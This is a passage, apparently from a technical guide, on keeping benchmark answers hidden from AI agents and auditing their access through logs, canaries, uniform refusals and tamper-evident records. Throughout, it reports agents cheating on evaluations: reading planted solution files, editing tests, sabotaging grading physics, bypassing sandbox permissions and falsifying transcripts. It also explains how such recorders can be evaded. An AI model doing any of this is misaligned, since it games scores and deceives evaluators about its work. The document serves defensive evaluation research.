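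The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any member. Changing one hidden item barely changes the probability of any reply, so the analyst can't learn much about that item.

With high probability, every answer is within a chosen error of the true value until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, and the number of failed checks can grow almost as fast as the square of that size. The proof assumes that the holdout items are independent random draws from the population of interest and each question is about an average of values between 0 and 1.

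Both proofs require many hidden items despite these growth rates, because the constants are large. An operator who wants 1,000 answers to be within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence, with a budget of ten failed checks, needs about 17 million hidden items for the proof to apply. For 1,000 submissions to the Ladder, the corresponding figure is roughly 43,000, though the Ladder guarantees the accuracy of only the best score. Agent benchmarks often have a few hundred tasks, so neither proof guarantees much for them.

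Both methods can work with much less data than their proofs require. In the experiment with random labels, Dwork and colleagues used less noise than the theory calls for, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63% accuracy. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) recommends the Ladder for leaderboards because it is more accurate there. Thresholdout suits an agent that has public tests similar to the hidden ones, because the public tests can serve as the training set.

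### Whether people overfit hidden tests in practice

In 2015, Hardt described unreliable leaderboards as a widely observed problem in machine-learning contests. Later tests found less overfitting than the theory allows. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study that used fresh test sets for a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Other researchers built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models scored 3 to 15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14% lower on the new ImageNet set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) attributes these drops largely to differences between the old and new data, and reports that the models kept their ranking.

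Fregonara and colleagues tested the effect directly by training 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a model with different settings, such as the learning rate. They picked one version by its score on separate validation data and one by its score on the test set, then compared the two on the test set. Choosing by the test set gave a significant advantage on every benchmark, but in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs there was no gain, nearly always because both methods picked the same version. For 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in their main results, the average gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. Rankings barely changed as long as all the models were tuned on the same data.

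One likely reason is that researchers don't use scores the way an attacker would. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the old one is in effect following the Ladder. Another reason, given in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), is that overfitting is harder when each question has many possible answers. That should protect tasks with string answers, like ABS, more than yes/no tasks.

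These studies are reassuring about people who choose among a few dozen settings. They are weaker evidence about an agent that can submit thousands of times and tries to learn how the scorer works, as the agents in the July 2026 incident did. The EvoTrias experiment is closer to that case. In that experiment, the systems that received scores but couldn't read the evaluator overfitted very little, but they weren't trying to extract the test data.

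### How much feedback to give an agent

The safest policy is to grade the work after the agent has stopped and tell it nothing. SplitBench does this, so the agent can't use the verdicts during that run. The developer still sees the score and may adjust the next model in response, which makes each new model another submission to the same hidden set.

Without feedback, a benchmark can't measure how well an agent learns from its mistakes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) compares two feedback policies. It has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to unlock the next. In Trial 1, the agent gets one submission per level and no diagnostic feedback. The agent can still tell whether it passed, because the next level opens. A task can end after zero to five passed levels, so the agent learns at most 2.6 bits per task from the six possible outcomes.

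In Trial 2, an agent that fails a level learns which broad category of grading criteria it failed and may submit once more. The individual criteria (about 27 per level on average) and the reference answers stay hidden. The grader runs in an isolated environment in both trials.

Of the 17 combinations of model and agent software, 16 completed more levels in Trial 2, with a median gain of 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 27.0% to 40.2%. Trial 2 adds both feedback and a second attempt, so the comparison can't show how much the feedback contributed. A third trial with a second attempt but no feedback would separate the two effects.

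With only one submission allowed, an agent that fails the first level also gets no credit for the other four, even if it could have passed them. In Trial 1, Claude Opus 5 passed the first level in 79% of tasks and all five levels in only 20%. The later levels may be harder, but the score also depends on how often the agent is right on its first try.

*RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which teams of coding agents turn recurring problems into rules for their shared work. While they work, the agents see the output of the public tests, including the reasons for failures. The hidden tests are kept separate. The functions that run them return only totals and pass rates, and the final grading takes place after the agents have finished. One workload, a small file-storage program, has 35 hidden cases. The total number passed carries at most 5.2 bits of information, compared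 with up to 35 bits for a list of individual results.

A total score gives an agent little help in fixing a bug, because learning that 31 of 35 cases passed tells it that something is wrong but not where to look. Relic's agents can debug with the public tests, so the benchmark's builder has to write two sets of tests that cover similar behaviour. If the public set is too narrow, an honest agent may fail hidden cases because it had no sign that the behaviour they test mattered.

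Some tasks, such as program evolution, can't work without frequent scores. For these, the operator can use one set of items for the scores the agent sees as it works and another for the final result. Kaggle's photo contest used 3,600 items for its public leaderboard and another 8,400 for the final ranking. Contestants could overfit the public items without improving their final score. This method requires extra test material, and it works only if the agent chooses its final submission before seeing any result from the second set.

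Feedback is safe to give when it doesn't depend on anything hidden. If a task requires a JSON file with certain fields, the harness can check the format against the published instructions before it calls the grader. A detailed error message about a missing field then reveals nothing about the answers and keeps the agent from failing over a formatting mistake.

### Refusing a request without confirming a guess

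An agent can also learn from a refusal. If it asks a file server for `slice_step_answers.json` and the server replies "forbidden" (code 403), the agent can infer that a file with that name exists. RFC 9110, the standard that defines HTTP, allows a server to reply "not found" (code 404) instead to hide the existence of a forbidden file, so after a 404 the agent can't tell whether the file exists.

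The names of hidden test files can help an agent even if it can't read the files. A name like `slice_zero_step_error` would reveal which edge case to handle. If requests for existing and nonexistent files get different replies, the agent can also guess names one at a time and learn up to one bit from each guess.

The operator should therefore give the same response to every request for something the agent isn't allowed to have, whether or not it exists. The error code and wording must be identical, and the response time should match as closely as possible. If the server takes longer to refuse a real file than to report a missing one, the agent can still tell which files exist.

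The evaluator's log should record the true reason for each refusal, including whether the file existed and which rule blocked it. Otherwise, a reviewer couldn't tell a request for the real answer file from a mistyped path. The operator also needs this information to find mistakes in the access rules. The agent must not be able to read the log, since it contains the details that the uniform reply withholds.

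Uniform refusals can mislead honest agents. If a faulty rule blocks a file that the task requires, the agent sees "not found" and may waste time looking for the file or try to recreate it. The instructions can help by listing the files the agent should have and explaining that all other requests get the same reply. An agent that can't open a listed file then knows the setup is broken and can report it, and the operator can use the log to find which rule to fix.

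## Recording access attempts from outside the agent's environment

Counting the entries in the evaluator's log gives only a rough estimate of how often agents try to reach the answers, because an entry doesn't show whether the agent was looking for them, and some ways of getting them leave no entry. The count is only meaningful if the operator knows which event it measures and what the recorder can't detect.

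### Exposure, attempt, access and use

A count of access has to keep four events apart.

| Event | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exposure | The agent could reach protected material, whether or not it did |
| Access attempt | The agent or its code requested protected material, and the system granted or refused the request |
| Successful access | The system granted the request, so the content reached the agent or its code |
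| Use | The content affected the work that the grader judged |

All four can happen in one run of the ABS task. Suppose the operator has overlooked a backup of the tests in a system folder and an old test log in the repository, both in the agent's container.

1. The agent never looks in the system folder. The backup is an exposure without an attempt.
2. The agent tries to download the newest release of ABS, which contains the official fix, and the network proxy refuses. This is an attempt without access.
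3. After finishing the slice code, the agent searches the repository for the word "slice". The search prints a line from the old test log that gives `"ace"` as an expected value. The agent has now accessed an expected answer, but it changes nothing in response, so it hasn't used it.
4. The agent isn't sure which error message a step of zero should produce. It opens the old log, finds the message and copies it. This is use.

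The run contains two exposures, three attempts, two successful accesses and one use. An operator could truthfully report any of these numbers as "access to protected material". The four categories also aren't always successive steps, because the agent tried to get the new release even though it was never accessible.

Use is the hardest of the four to establish. Occasionally an agent admits it, as in one run from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, where Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read a test file containing the full reference solution and that this was why its program matched so exactly. Otherwise, an auditor can compare the submitted work with the reference. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, did this for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In the runs where agents had reached the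 reference proofs, the similarity between submission and reference was 0.99 to 1.00 out of 1. But short proofs often look alike even when nobody copied, so Lwin uses similarity only to choose which proofs a person should inspect.

### Where the recorder can sit

When an agent's program opens a file or a web page, the request passes through several layers of software and can be recorded at any of them.

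| Position | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | Files that this program opens, and which script opened them | Files opened by other programs that it starts |
| In the operating system | Files opened by any program | What the program did with the content |
| At a network proxy | Every outside address the agent contacts through it | Local files, and the content of encrypted requests |
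| At the grader's interface | Every submission and every request for a result | Anything the agent obtained without asking the grader |

A recorder inside the agent's process is the easiest to build and has access to the most information about a request's purpose. However, the agent's code runs in the same process and may be able to switch the recorder off.

The operating system handles every request to open a file, so recording requests there also captures those made by programs that the agent's code starts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* uses a Linux feature that reports each read or write to its planted files. The monitoring program runs in the agent's own container. This is good enough for measuring how often agents take an obvious opportunity, but an agent with administrator rights could stop the program. Since containers share the host's kernel, an operator can also record file access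 from the host, where the agent has no account.

A recorder at the grader's interface can capture every access attempt if the agent has no other way to act. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* relies on this for its text-based games, where every move passes through a wrapper around the game that can detect with certainty whether the move reads a planted file. An agent with a command line isn't limited to such moves, because one command can start a program that opens a thousand files.

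An agent can learn about hidden code without any forbidden access. *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from Alibaba, gives agents a running application and asks them to rebuild it without seeing its code. In one run, the operating system refused every attempt to open the application's files. The agent then read the list of running programs, which was open to anyone on the machine, and learned which toolkit the application used. A file log would show only the failed attempts, not what the agent learned from the list. The information helped little, as the rebuilt application passed only 3.6% of the programmatic tests.

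The agent's code can also act after the agent has stopped. *BenchShield* describes an agent that had to write a program to plan movements for a two-legged robot. During grading, the submitted program changed the robot's physical model so that the robot weighed almost nothing, which made nearly any movement acceptable. While working, the agent only wrote its own file, as the task required. Even a complete record of the grading run would have shown the grader's process changing the model, because the submitted code ran inside that process, so someone had to read the submission to find the cause.

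Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore recommend using software outside the agent's environment to record code generation, tool calls and file access together. They also suggest tagging outside information as it enters, so that an auditor can follow it through the agent's work. This would help show whether the agent used the information it accessed, but a tag is easily lost when the agent rewrites a text in its own words.

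### Protecting and testing the log

The agents behind the July 2026 break-in falsified parts of some transcripts, so a log needs protection from the agent it describes. The recorder should send each entry to a machine the agent can't reach as soon as the event happens, because an agent that takes over its container can alter anything still stored there. If the entries carry consecutive numbers, an auditor will also notice when some are missing.

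The log has to correspond to the work that the grader judged. Lwin found that in 5 of 97 cases the proof stored on disk differed from the one the agent had submitted, because several runs had reused the same folder. The framework now computes a digest of each proof (a short code that changes if the proof changes) and accepts a proof only if the digest matches across the submission, the review and the stored file.

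An empty log may mean that the agent behaved well or that the recorder was broken. The operator can tell which by making a forbidden request before the run and checking that it fails and appears in the log. *RECREATIONWORLD* does part of this. Before each run, a test program with the agent's exact permissions confirms that it can't read the protected folders and can write to the workspace. If the test fails, the harness records an infrastructure failure instead of a score for the model. The test also finds exposed folders before an agent does.

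### File logs under four sets of rules

In March 2026, Atinafu and Cohen tested how well file logs and access rules work in machine-learning tasks. The agent had to improve a model that predicted credit risk, classified small images or detected whether a sentence was positive. It could cheat by changing the scoring program or by training the model on the held-out test data. The logger, which ran inside the task's process, labelled each file as training, validation, test or leaked data and recorded whether the rules had blocked the read.

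A scripted attacker tried both kinds of cheating under four sets of rules. Each set had 120 runs for each of two language models.

| Rules | Runs with a false score | Runs with test data read in training |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| Score calculated by a clean outside copy | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% |

Each defence stopped one kind of cheating and had no effect on the other. Under the last set of rules, the log still recorded a blocked read in every run, so an operator would report 100% if they counted attempts and 0% if they counted successful accesses.

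The detectors raised no false alarms in 120 control runs for each combination of model and rules. This was an easy test, because the control agent made no changes to the files. An honest agent that edits the scoring program to fix a bug, or searches through every folder, would be a much harder test. In 11 of the 240 unprotected control runs, the reported score differed from the trusted one without any sign of cheating. Atinafu and Cohen labelled these runs inconclusive rather than cheating.

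They also ran two types of agent that had instructions to improve the score but none to cheat. With both language models, these agents tried to change the scoring program in 50% of runs. This could mean that one type tried every time and the other never did. The paper's text gives only the combined rate for the two types, so readers can't check this, and the 50% shouldn't be read as a typical agent's tendency to cheat. Any edit to the scoring program counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose.

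The logger recorded no attempt by these agents to read the test data, but it could miss reads by separately started programs. The language models were also very small (TinyLlama has about 1 billion parameters and the Qwen model 7 billion), so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a current agent would do. The result about the defences should generalize better, because it depends on which files the rules protect rather than on the model.

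Calculating the score outside the agent's workspace added about 25–31% to the median running time with these agents, but the full protection added only about 2% in the control runs. Agents that keep making changes trigger more evaluations, and each evaluation requires a trusted calculation. The logger ran under all four sets of rules, so neither figure includes the time spent on logging.

### Following a run from setup to score

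File logs record individual events. *BenchShield*, from September 2026, instead checks whether the sequence of events that produced a score was legitimate. It divides a run into six stages: setting up the environment, the agent's work, the handover of the submitted files, grading, collecting the score, and releasing logs or feedback. Seven rules apply to these stages:

1. Protected material stays hidden from the agent.
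2. The agent can't control anything that belongs to the grader.
3. Only files that the task declares as submissions reach the grader.
4. The score comes from the grader's trusted output.
5. Crashes, timeouts and malformed output don't count as passes.
6. Logs, feedback and leftovers don't carry secrets into later runs.
7. Work that passes is what the benchmark meant to ask for.

Software can check the first six by tracking who could read or change what. The seventh requires judgement, so the system passes selected evidence to AI auditors, each of which receives only the material for its own question. Their findings can flag a run but can't alter the recorded events. Each run gets one of four verdicts. *Checked* means the run followed the rules. *VectorExposed* means a way to cheat existed but nothing suggests the agent used it. *AgentViolation* means the agent tried or used a forbidden route.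 *Inconclusive* means the evidence was missing or contradictory.

These verdicts separate exposure from the agent's behaviour, but *AgentViolation* combines attempts, successful access and use. In one case, an agent couldn't write to the folder for graded results, so it used the sandbox's control service to put its answer there. The grader later rejected the file and the score was zero, but the run still counts as a violation. That is reasonable for judging behaviour, though an auditor who wants to know how many scores are false also has to look at the outcome.

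The researchers tested the system on 144 runs whose correct verdicts they knew.

| Kind of run | Checked | VectorExposed | AgentViolation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no way to cheat | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, with a way to cheat | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Cheating | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

Of the 126 definite verdicts, 121 (96%) were correct. Counting inconclusive runs as errors lowers accuracy to 84%. No cheating run was certified as clean, which matters most to someone relying on the certificate.

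The three false accusations matter more when cheating is rare. Suppose 1,000 agents run tasks that offer a way to cheat, and 50 of them cheat. At the rates in the table, leaving aside inconclusive runs, the system would correctly accuse about 48 agents and wrongly accuse about 71. Most accusations would be false, so a person should check each one before the operator publishes it. Three errors in 40 runs are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but even a third of that rate would make about one accusation in three false.

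A language model that saw only the task, the transcript and the result did much worse, with 36% accuracy. This figure comes from a separate sample of 40 runs and a simpler yes-or-no question, so the gap between 36% and 96% doesn't measure exactly how much the extra records help. The researchers' conclusion that transcripts don't contain enough information doesn't explain a score this low, because guessing would be right about half the time on an evenly split sample. The model missed 65% of the cheating runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones, so something in the transcripts must have misled it. Perhaps it reacted to suspicious commands that had no effect and missed inconspicuous copying.

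Even this system relies partly on the agent's own requests. It reconstructs the agent's actions from the tool calls that pass between the agent and the harness, inferring the files and addresses involved from each shell command. If it can't interpret a command, it doesn't certify the run. It can miss network connections that programs open directly, which a recorder at the network boundary would catch.

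The researchers found cheating in 69% of the runs they selected, but this is not an estimate of how often agents cheat in general. They picked 456 runs from more than 31,000, including some in which someone had deliberately provoked cheating. From SkillsBench, for example, they took 55 of 23,648 runs and found cheating in 48. That is 87% of the selected runs but only 0.2% of all SkillsBench runs. The true rate for that benchmark is at least 0.2% but otherwise unknown, because nobody checked the remaining runs in the same way.

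The sample is more useful for comparing defences. For each confirmed case of cheating, the researchers asked whether a given protection would have made it impossible on its own.

| Protection | Routes it would have removed |
|---|---|
| Separate grading environment | 82–95% of the affected tasks under each of rules 1 to 4 |
| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Most of what the separate environment removed under rule 1 |
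| Unprivileged account for the agent | About half under rules 1 and 2 |
| Read-only task files | A third under rule 2 |
| Tighter limits on system operations | About 2% |
| Blocked network | About 2% |

None of the six helped with rules 5 and 7, which depend on how the grader interprets what it receives. Blocking the network did little because the cheating in this sample was mostly local. On benchmarks built from public bug fixes, such as SWE-Bench Pro, the web was a major source of copied answers, so operators shouldn't conclude from this table that they can leave the network open.

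### Searching old transcripts

Many evaluators have only transcripts because they ran the agents without a recorder. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's NIST, built an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. The rates below come from *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, late 2025).

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of runs that passed by cheating |
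|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | Finding answers on the internet | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Getting around the tests, for example by disabling a check | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashing a server without using the intended security flaw | 4.8% |

These rates are lower bounds, because the tool may have missed some cases. Few of the successful cases should be false alarms, since CAISI had people confirm each one. The rates are also averages over models of very different ability. All four successful internet lookups on Cybench came from the newer models in the review, three from GPT-5 and one from o3, so today's agents could have quite different rates.

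Only the first two rows of the table involve protected material. An agent can disable a check or flood a server with data without accessing any answers, so even a perfect access log would miss this kind of cheating, which is the most common in the table. Reviewers found it in the transcripts because they were looking at how the agent had solved the task.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successes. In one comparison, all 14 models tried on at least one Cybench task to guess the secret string that solves the puzzle, and none succeeded. Agents also changed SWE-bench's test files, which the harness restores before grading. Counting only successes would miss this behavior, but a total of all attempts would be large and show little about how the scores were affected.

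Reviewers can also tell apart cases that a simple rule would treat as the same. Claude Opus 4 sometimes looked at later versions of a project in the Git history, but CAISI found no case where it had viewed the official fix for its own task.

### What a count of attempts means

A proxy that refuses forbidden requests makes access attempts easy to count, because each refusal is a failed attempt. Lwin used one to test an existing proof-writing agent, Numina-Lean-Agent, on tasks from public code repositories. The proxy allowed connections only to the model's provider. In 26 of the 86 tasks with an audited log, the agent's programs made a total of 425 requests to code-hosting sites, and the proxy refused them all.

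Roughly 30% of the tasks contained at least one attempt, and the 425 requests average about 16 per affected task. Many may be retries, since programs often repeat a failed download automatically, and some may have come from build tools fetching ordinary components. The reference proofs were public, but Lwin didn't establish whether any of the requests would have retrieved one. These uncertainties don't affect the score, because no request got through, but they matter a great deal if the 425 requests are cited as evidence of cheating.

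*RECREATIONWORLD* counts attempts in four categories: contacting outside networks, opening protected folders, taking apart the reference application, and trying to gain higher privileges. It reports the average number of attempts per run, counting every matching operation whether it succeeded, failed or was blocked. The researchers state that these counts do not establish successful access or malicious intent.

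Keeping the categories separate showed that, among the compared models, GPT-6 Astra had the second-highest rate of network attempts but the lowest rate for protected folders, which a single total would have hidden. GLM-5.3 had the highest rate in every category, but it also took the most turns on four of the five platforms, so it had more opportunities to trigger a detector. Dividing by the number of turns would show how much of the difference remains.

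An average also hides how the attempts are distributed. An average of one attempt per run could mean that every agent tried once, or that one in a hundred tried a hundred times. The share of runs with at least one attempt distinguishes these cases, and operators can calculate it from the same log.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* counts runs in which the agent accessed planted files. These files are open to the agent, so the count covers successful accesses, not failed attempts. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened or changed planted files in 34.5% of its runs. A general request to avoid unintended solutions lowered this to 15.9%, and an explicit ban on solution and test files lowered it to zero. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the general request raised the rate from 47.7% to 59.8%. It still opened or changed the files in 16.3% of runs when the prompt banned the specific folder containing them.

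The timing suggests that these counts mix deliberate cheating with ordinary exploration. In half of the general-request runs with a recorded access, the first access came in the first quarter of the run. In *BenchShield*, the median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through, after the agents had done some honest work. The planted folder is easy to notice when an agent first looks around, so some early reads may come from curiosity.

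### Canaries

A canary is a random value that the operator plants among protected material, and an honest solver has no reason to read or reproduce it. For the ABS task, it could be a comment with 32 random characters in the file of expected answers. Developers already use canaries to check whether a model has trained on a benchmark. Abdelnabi and colleagues want evaluators to put them in everything that an agent might read during a run and that could help it cheat. They argue that if an agent reproduces a canary, nobody should trust its score.

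If the operator plants an unguessable value in a protected file and that value turns up in the agent's submission, the file or a copy of it must have reached the agent or its code, even if every access log is empty. If the operator plants a different value in each file and each run, the value also identifies which file leaked, and a value from an earlier run shows that information passed between runs.

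The canary value has to be newly generated. A model may have memorised the public canary strings that many benchmarks include, so an agent that writes one of those hasn't necessarily opened a hidden file.

A canary in the agent's output proves access, but not intent or use. A broad search can print the whole file, including the canary, into the transcript even if the agent never pays attention to it. To detect use, an operator could plant a wrong answer, such as a file that gives `"acf"` as the result of `"abcdef"[::2]`. A correct interpreter returns `"ace"`, so if the agent's interpreter returns `"acf"`, the agent probably copied the planted answer. But the false value could mislead an honest agent that comes across it, so it belongs only where the agent has no legitimate reason to look.

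The operator learns much less when no canary appears than when one does. An agent can read only the line it needs, or copy an answer without the canary in the comment beside it. It may also compress the file or otherwise change the canary's form, so that a search for the original characters finds nothing. Some protected files may also have no canary. If 10 of 100 protected files contain one and an agent reads a single file at random, there is a 90% chance that the file has none.

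An agent that knows where the canaries are can avoid them or remove them from what it copies, so the operator has to keep their values and locations secret. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the operator can still publish that a benchmark uses canaries, and even the program that creates them. Once a canary appears in a transcript that others may see, the operator should replace it and move it, because a later agent could have learned from that transcript to avoid or remove it.

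## Publishing access counts without revealing what was protected

An operator may want to publish how often agents tried to access the answers. A recorder outside the agent's environment logs that information, but the log also contains much of what the operator is trying to hide. Suppose one model attempts the ABS task 40 times and the recorder logs seven requests.

| Entry | Time | Run | Resource | Operation | Outcome |
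|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | 17 | `/grader/slice_zero_step_error` | Open | Refused |
| 2 | 10:02:12 | 17 | `/grader/slice_zero_step_error` | Open | Refused |
| 3 | 10:09:40 | 17 | Newest ABS release at the package registry | Download | Refused |
| 4 | 10:31:05 | 18 | `/workspace/old_test.log` | Read | Granted, printed `"ace"` |
| 5 | 10:44:52 | 21 | `/grader/case_052` | Open | Refused, canary |
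| 6 | 10:44:53 | 21 | `/grader/case_109` | Open | Refused |
| 7 | 10:51:20 | 33 | `/grader/answers` | Open | Refused, no such file |

Anyone who reads this log learns that a hidden test covers a step of zero, that there are probably at least 109 cases, and that `case_052` is a canary. Entry 4 reveals an expected answer and the location of a file that may contain more. Even the failed guess in entry 7 helps a later agent, which can skip that name.

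### A private record and a public one

The operator can keep this log as a private record, with the time, run, resource, operation and outcome of every request, and publish a much coarser one:

| Run group | Class of resource | Attempts | Refused | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 40 runs | Grader's files | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| One model, 40 runs | Public copies of the fix | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One model, 40 runs | Leftover files in the container | 1 | 0 | 1 |

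The operator has to publish the counting rules too. Here, a request for a nonexistent file in the grader's folder counts as an attempt. If it didn't, a developer with the transcript of run 33 could tell from the total whether the guessed file existed. Repeated requests count separately, so entries 1 and 2 add two attempts even if the second was an automatic retry. The number of runs with at least one attempt, 4 of 40, is not inflated by repeats and reveals little more. The table should also include classes with no attempts, so that readers can tell them apart from classes that nobody monitored.

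No published benchmark seems to use this whole design, but its parts are well established. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) finds similar fields in compliance guidance on audit records, which also advises writing each record when the event happens instead of reconstructing it later.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes the closest existing system. It encrypts the full content of each agent action and stores it separately from a small record that holds a sequence number, a time, the tool's name and a digest of the content. Each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and can't read the rest. The recorder adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Its small records would still be too detailed to publish for a benchmark, because they show tool names and exact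 times.

### Replacing the names

An outside auditor may need to know whether five refusals concerned one file or five, without needing the file names. The operator could replace each name with its digest, using a hash function such as SHA-256. Nobody can work backwards from a digest to the name, but an attacker can guess the name and check the guess:

1. The attacker assumes that the names consist of words from the task and lists 200 likely ones, such as "slice", "zero", "step" and "error".
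2. There are 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, ways to string four of them together. A graphics card can hash them all in seconds.
3. If one of the results equals a digest in the log, the attacker has found the name.

A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a long secret key into the calculation. Without the key, an attacker can't compute the digest of a guess to compare with the published ones. The operator can instead assign each file a random identifier and keep the list of which identifier belongs to which file private. A keyed hash is easier to use on several machines because they only need to share the key, but anyone who steals the key can test guesses again.

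Either method gives a file the same label every time, which lets the auditor follow repeated requests. It also lets anyone with the labels build a profile of each file, so the operator should change the labels for every batch of runs.

### Fixing the answers before the runs

An auditor also needs to know that the operator didn't change the expected answers after seeing the results. The operator can show this with a commitment:

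1. Before the first run, the operator puts the protected material for a task into a file.
2. The operator generates a nonce, a long random number for one-time use.
3. The operator publishes the digest of the nonce and the file together, with a date.
4. Later, the operator gives the auditor the nonce and the file. The auditor recomputes the digest and checks that it matches.

The nonce stops outsiders from guessing the content. The answer to `chess-best-move` is one or more chess moves, each with a starting square and a destination. There are only 64 × 63 = 4,032 such moves and about 8 million pairs, so an attacker could check them all against a digest made without a nonce almost instantly.

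If every task has its own nonce, the operator can open the commitment for one task without revealing the others. The operator should publish all the commitments in one place, since it could otherwise secretly commit to several versions and later open the most convenient one. A matching digest proves that the material hasn't changed, but not that the answers are right or that the grader used them, so the auditor still has to read the tests and recompute some verdicts.

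### Checking entries and detecting deletions

The log grows during the runs, so the operator can't commit to all of it in advance. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that helps website owners notice false security certificates for their sites, solves this problem with a Merkle tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example with seven entries, which fits the ABS log.

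The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs: entries 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, with entry 7 left over. Pairing and hashing again gives one digest for entries 1 to 4 and another for entries 5 to 7. Hashing those two together gives the root, a single digest that depends on every entry.

To check that entry 4 is in the log, the auditor needs the entry and three digests, which cover entry 3, entries 1–2 and entries 5–7. The auditor hashes entry 4, combines the result with each of the three digests in turn, and compares the final digest with the published root. The other six entries stay hidden if each contains a random value. Otherwise the auditor could guess the content of entry 3 from its digest, just as an attacker could guess a file name.

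The tree also exposes later deletions. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had four entries. Once the log has seven, the operator supplies the digest for entries 5–7, and the auditor combines it with the saved root to compute the new root. If the operator had altered or removed any of the first four entries, the result wouldn't match the log's current root.

These proofs stay short as the log grows, because doubling the log adds only one digest to a proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 KB of proof.

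As Laurie and colleagues acknowledge, a dishonest operator can show different people different versions of a log. To prevent this, everyone has to see the same root. Bindschaedler and colleagues post theirs on a public blockchain, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider this worthwhile when the parties haven't agreed on anyone to trust. If a benchmark has a named auditor, the operator can instead send the auditor each root as it appears.

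The operator may eventually want to delete the sensitive content. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), each row's hash covers a digest of the content instead of the encrypted content itself, so auditors can still verify the log after the deletion.

### Accesses that nobody logged

If the agent in run 25 read the expected answers by a route that the recorder doesn't cover, the log, its root and every proof would be the same as if it had never read them.

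Zhao (2026) proves this formally in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. If two possible histories leave the same records, and a claim is true in only one of them, no reliable rule based on those records can confirm or reject the claim. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help, because they protect only the entries that someone wrote. A single authenticated access refutes the claim that no agent reached the answers, but confirming it requires an independent record that would have shown any access.

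In an experiment that Zhao cites, a harness that kept a hash chain over its own log detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a second log kept outside the harness detected all 28. The outside log comes from *Hearsay* (2026), which records every request to the model and every reply, then compares this log with the harness's account. Events found only in the outside log are omissions by the harness, and events found only in the harness's account are fabrications or rewrites.

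A benchmark operator can make a similar comparison if a file server holds the expected answers. If each grading reads the answer file once, 40 gradings should produce 40 reads in the server's log. Any additional read needs an explanation, even if the access recorder has no entry for it. This comparison misses copies that the server never handled, such as the old test log that run 18 found.

### What the counts reveal

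A table of counts can leak secrets even if it contains no names. If a row covered only run 18, the model's developer would learn from its single success that something the agent had read was protected. The developer, who has the transcript, could then find the old test log and the answers in it.

Publishing a separate access count for each file reveals more. If an agent's script requests `case_001` to `case_500`, and each file that exists gets its own row under a random identifier, the number of rows equals the number of hidden tests.

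Updating the public access counts live can reveal whether a file exists, even if the agent gets the same refusal either way. An agent with web access could request a file, receive "not found", and then check whether a count in the public table went up. If the table has separate rows for hidden tests and reference solutions, the row that went up also shows which kind of file the agent guessed. Frequent updates cause the same problem even if they aren't live, since anyone can subtract the totals after 40 runs from the totals after 41 to get the counts for the last run.

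The operator can reduce these leaks by combining runs and classes into larger groups, but the published table is then less detailed. If one model tries to get the answers in none of its 50 runs and another does in 10 of 50, the combined table shows only a single rate of 10% for the two models together. Leaving out small numbers while publishing the overall total doesn't work, because a reader who knows that the total is seven and the other rows are five and one can calculate that the missing number is one.

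Publishing the access counts only after a large batch of runs has finished keeps agents from using them as feedback. The counts stay exact, but readers may not learn about a problem until months after they have relied on the scores.

The operator can also add random noise to the count before publishing it. Differential privacy, which also supplies the noise in Thresholdout, scales the noise to the most that a single run could change the count. If the count is the number of runs with at least one attempt, a single run can change it by at most one. At a common setting (ε = 1, with Laplace noise), the published number is then within 3 of the true one 95% of the time.

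| True count | Likely published count | As a share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 40 runs | 1 to 7 | 2.5% to 17.5% |
| 400 of 4,000 runs | 397 to 403 | 9.9% to 10.1% |

Noise thus makes counts from small evaluations almost useless but barely affects those from large ones. Counts of individual requests need far more noise, because one run can make hundreds of requests. Even if the operator counts at most 20 requests per run, the margin grows from 3 to 60. The operator also shouldn't publish the same count repeatedly with fresh noise, since readers could average out the noise.

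The difference between zero successful accesses and one is too important to obscure. The operator can publish the exact number after replacing the exposed material.

### How to read a zero

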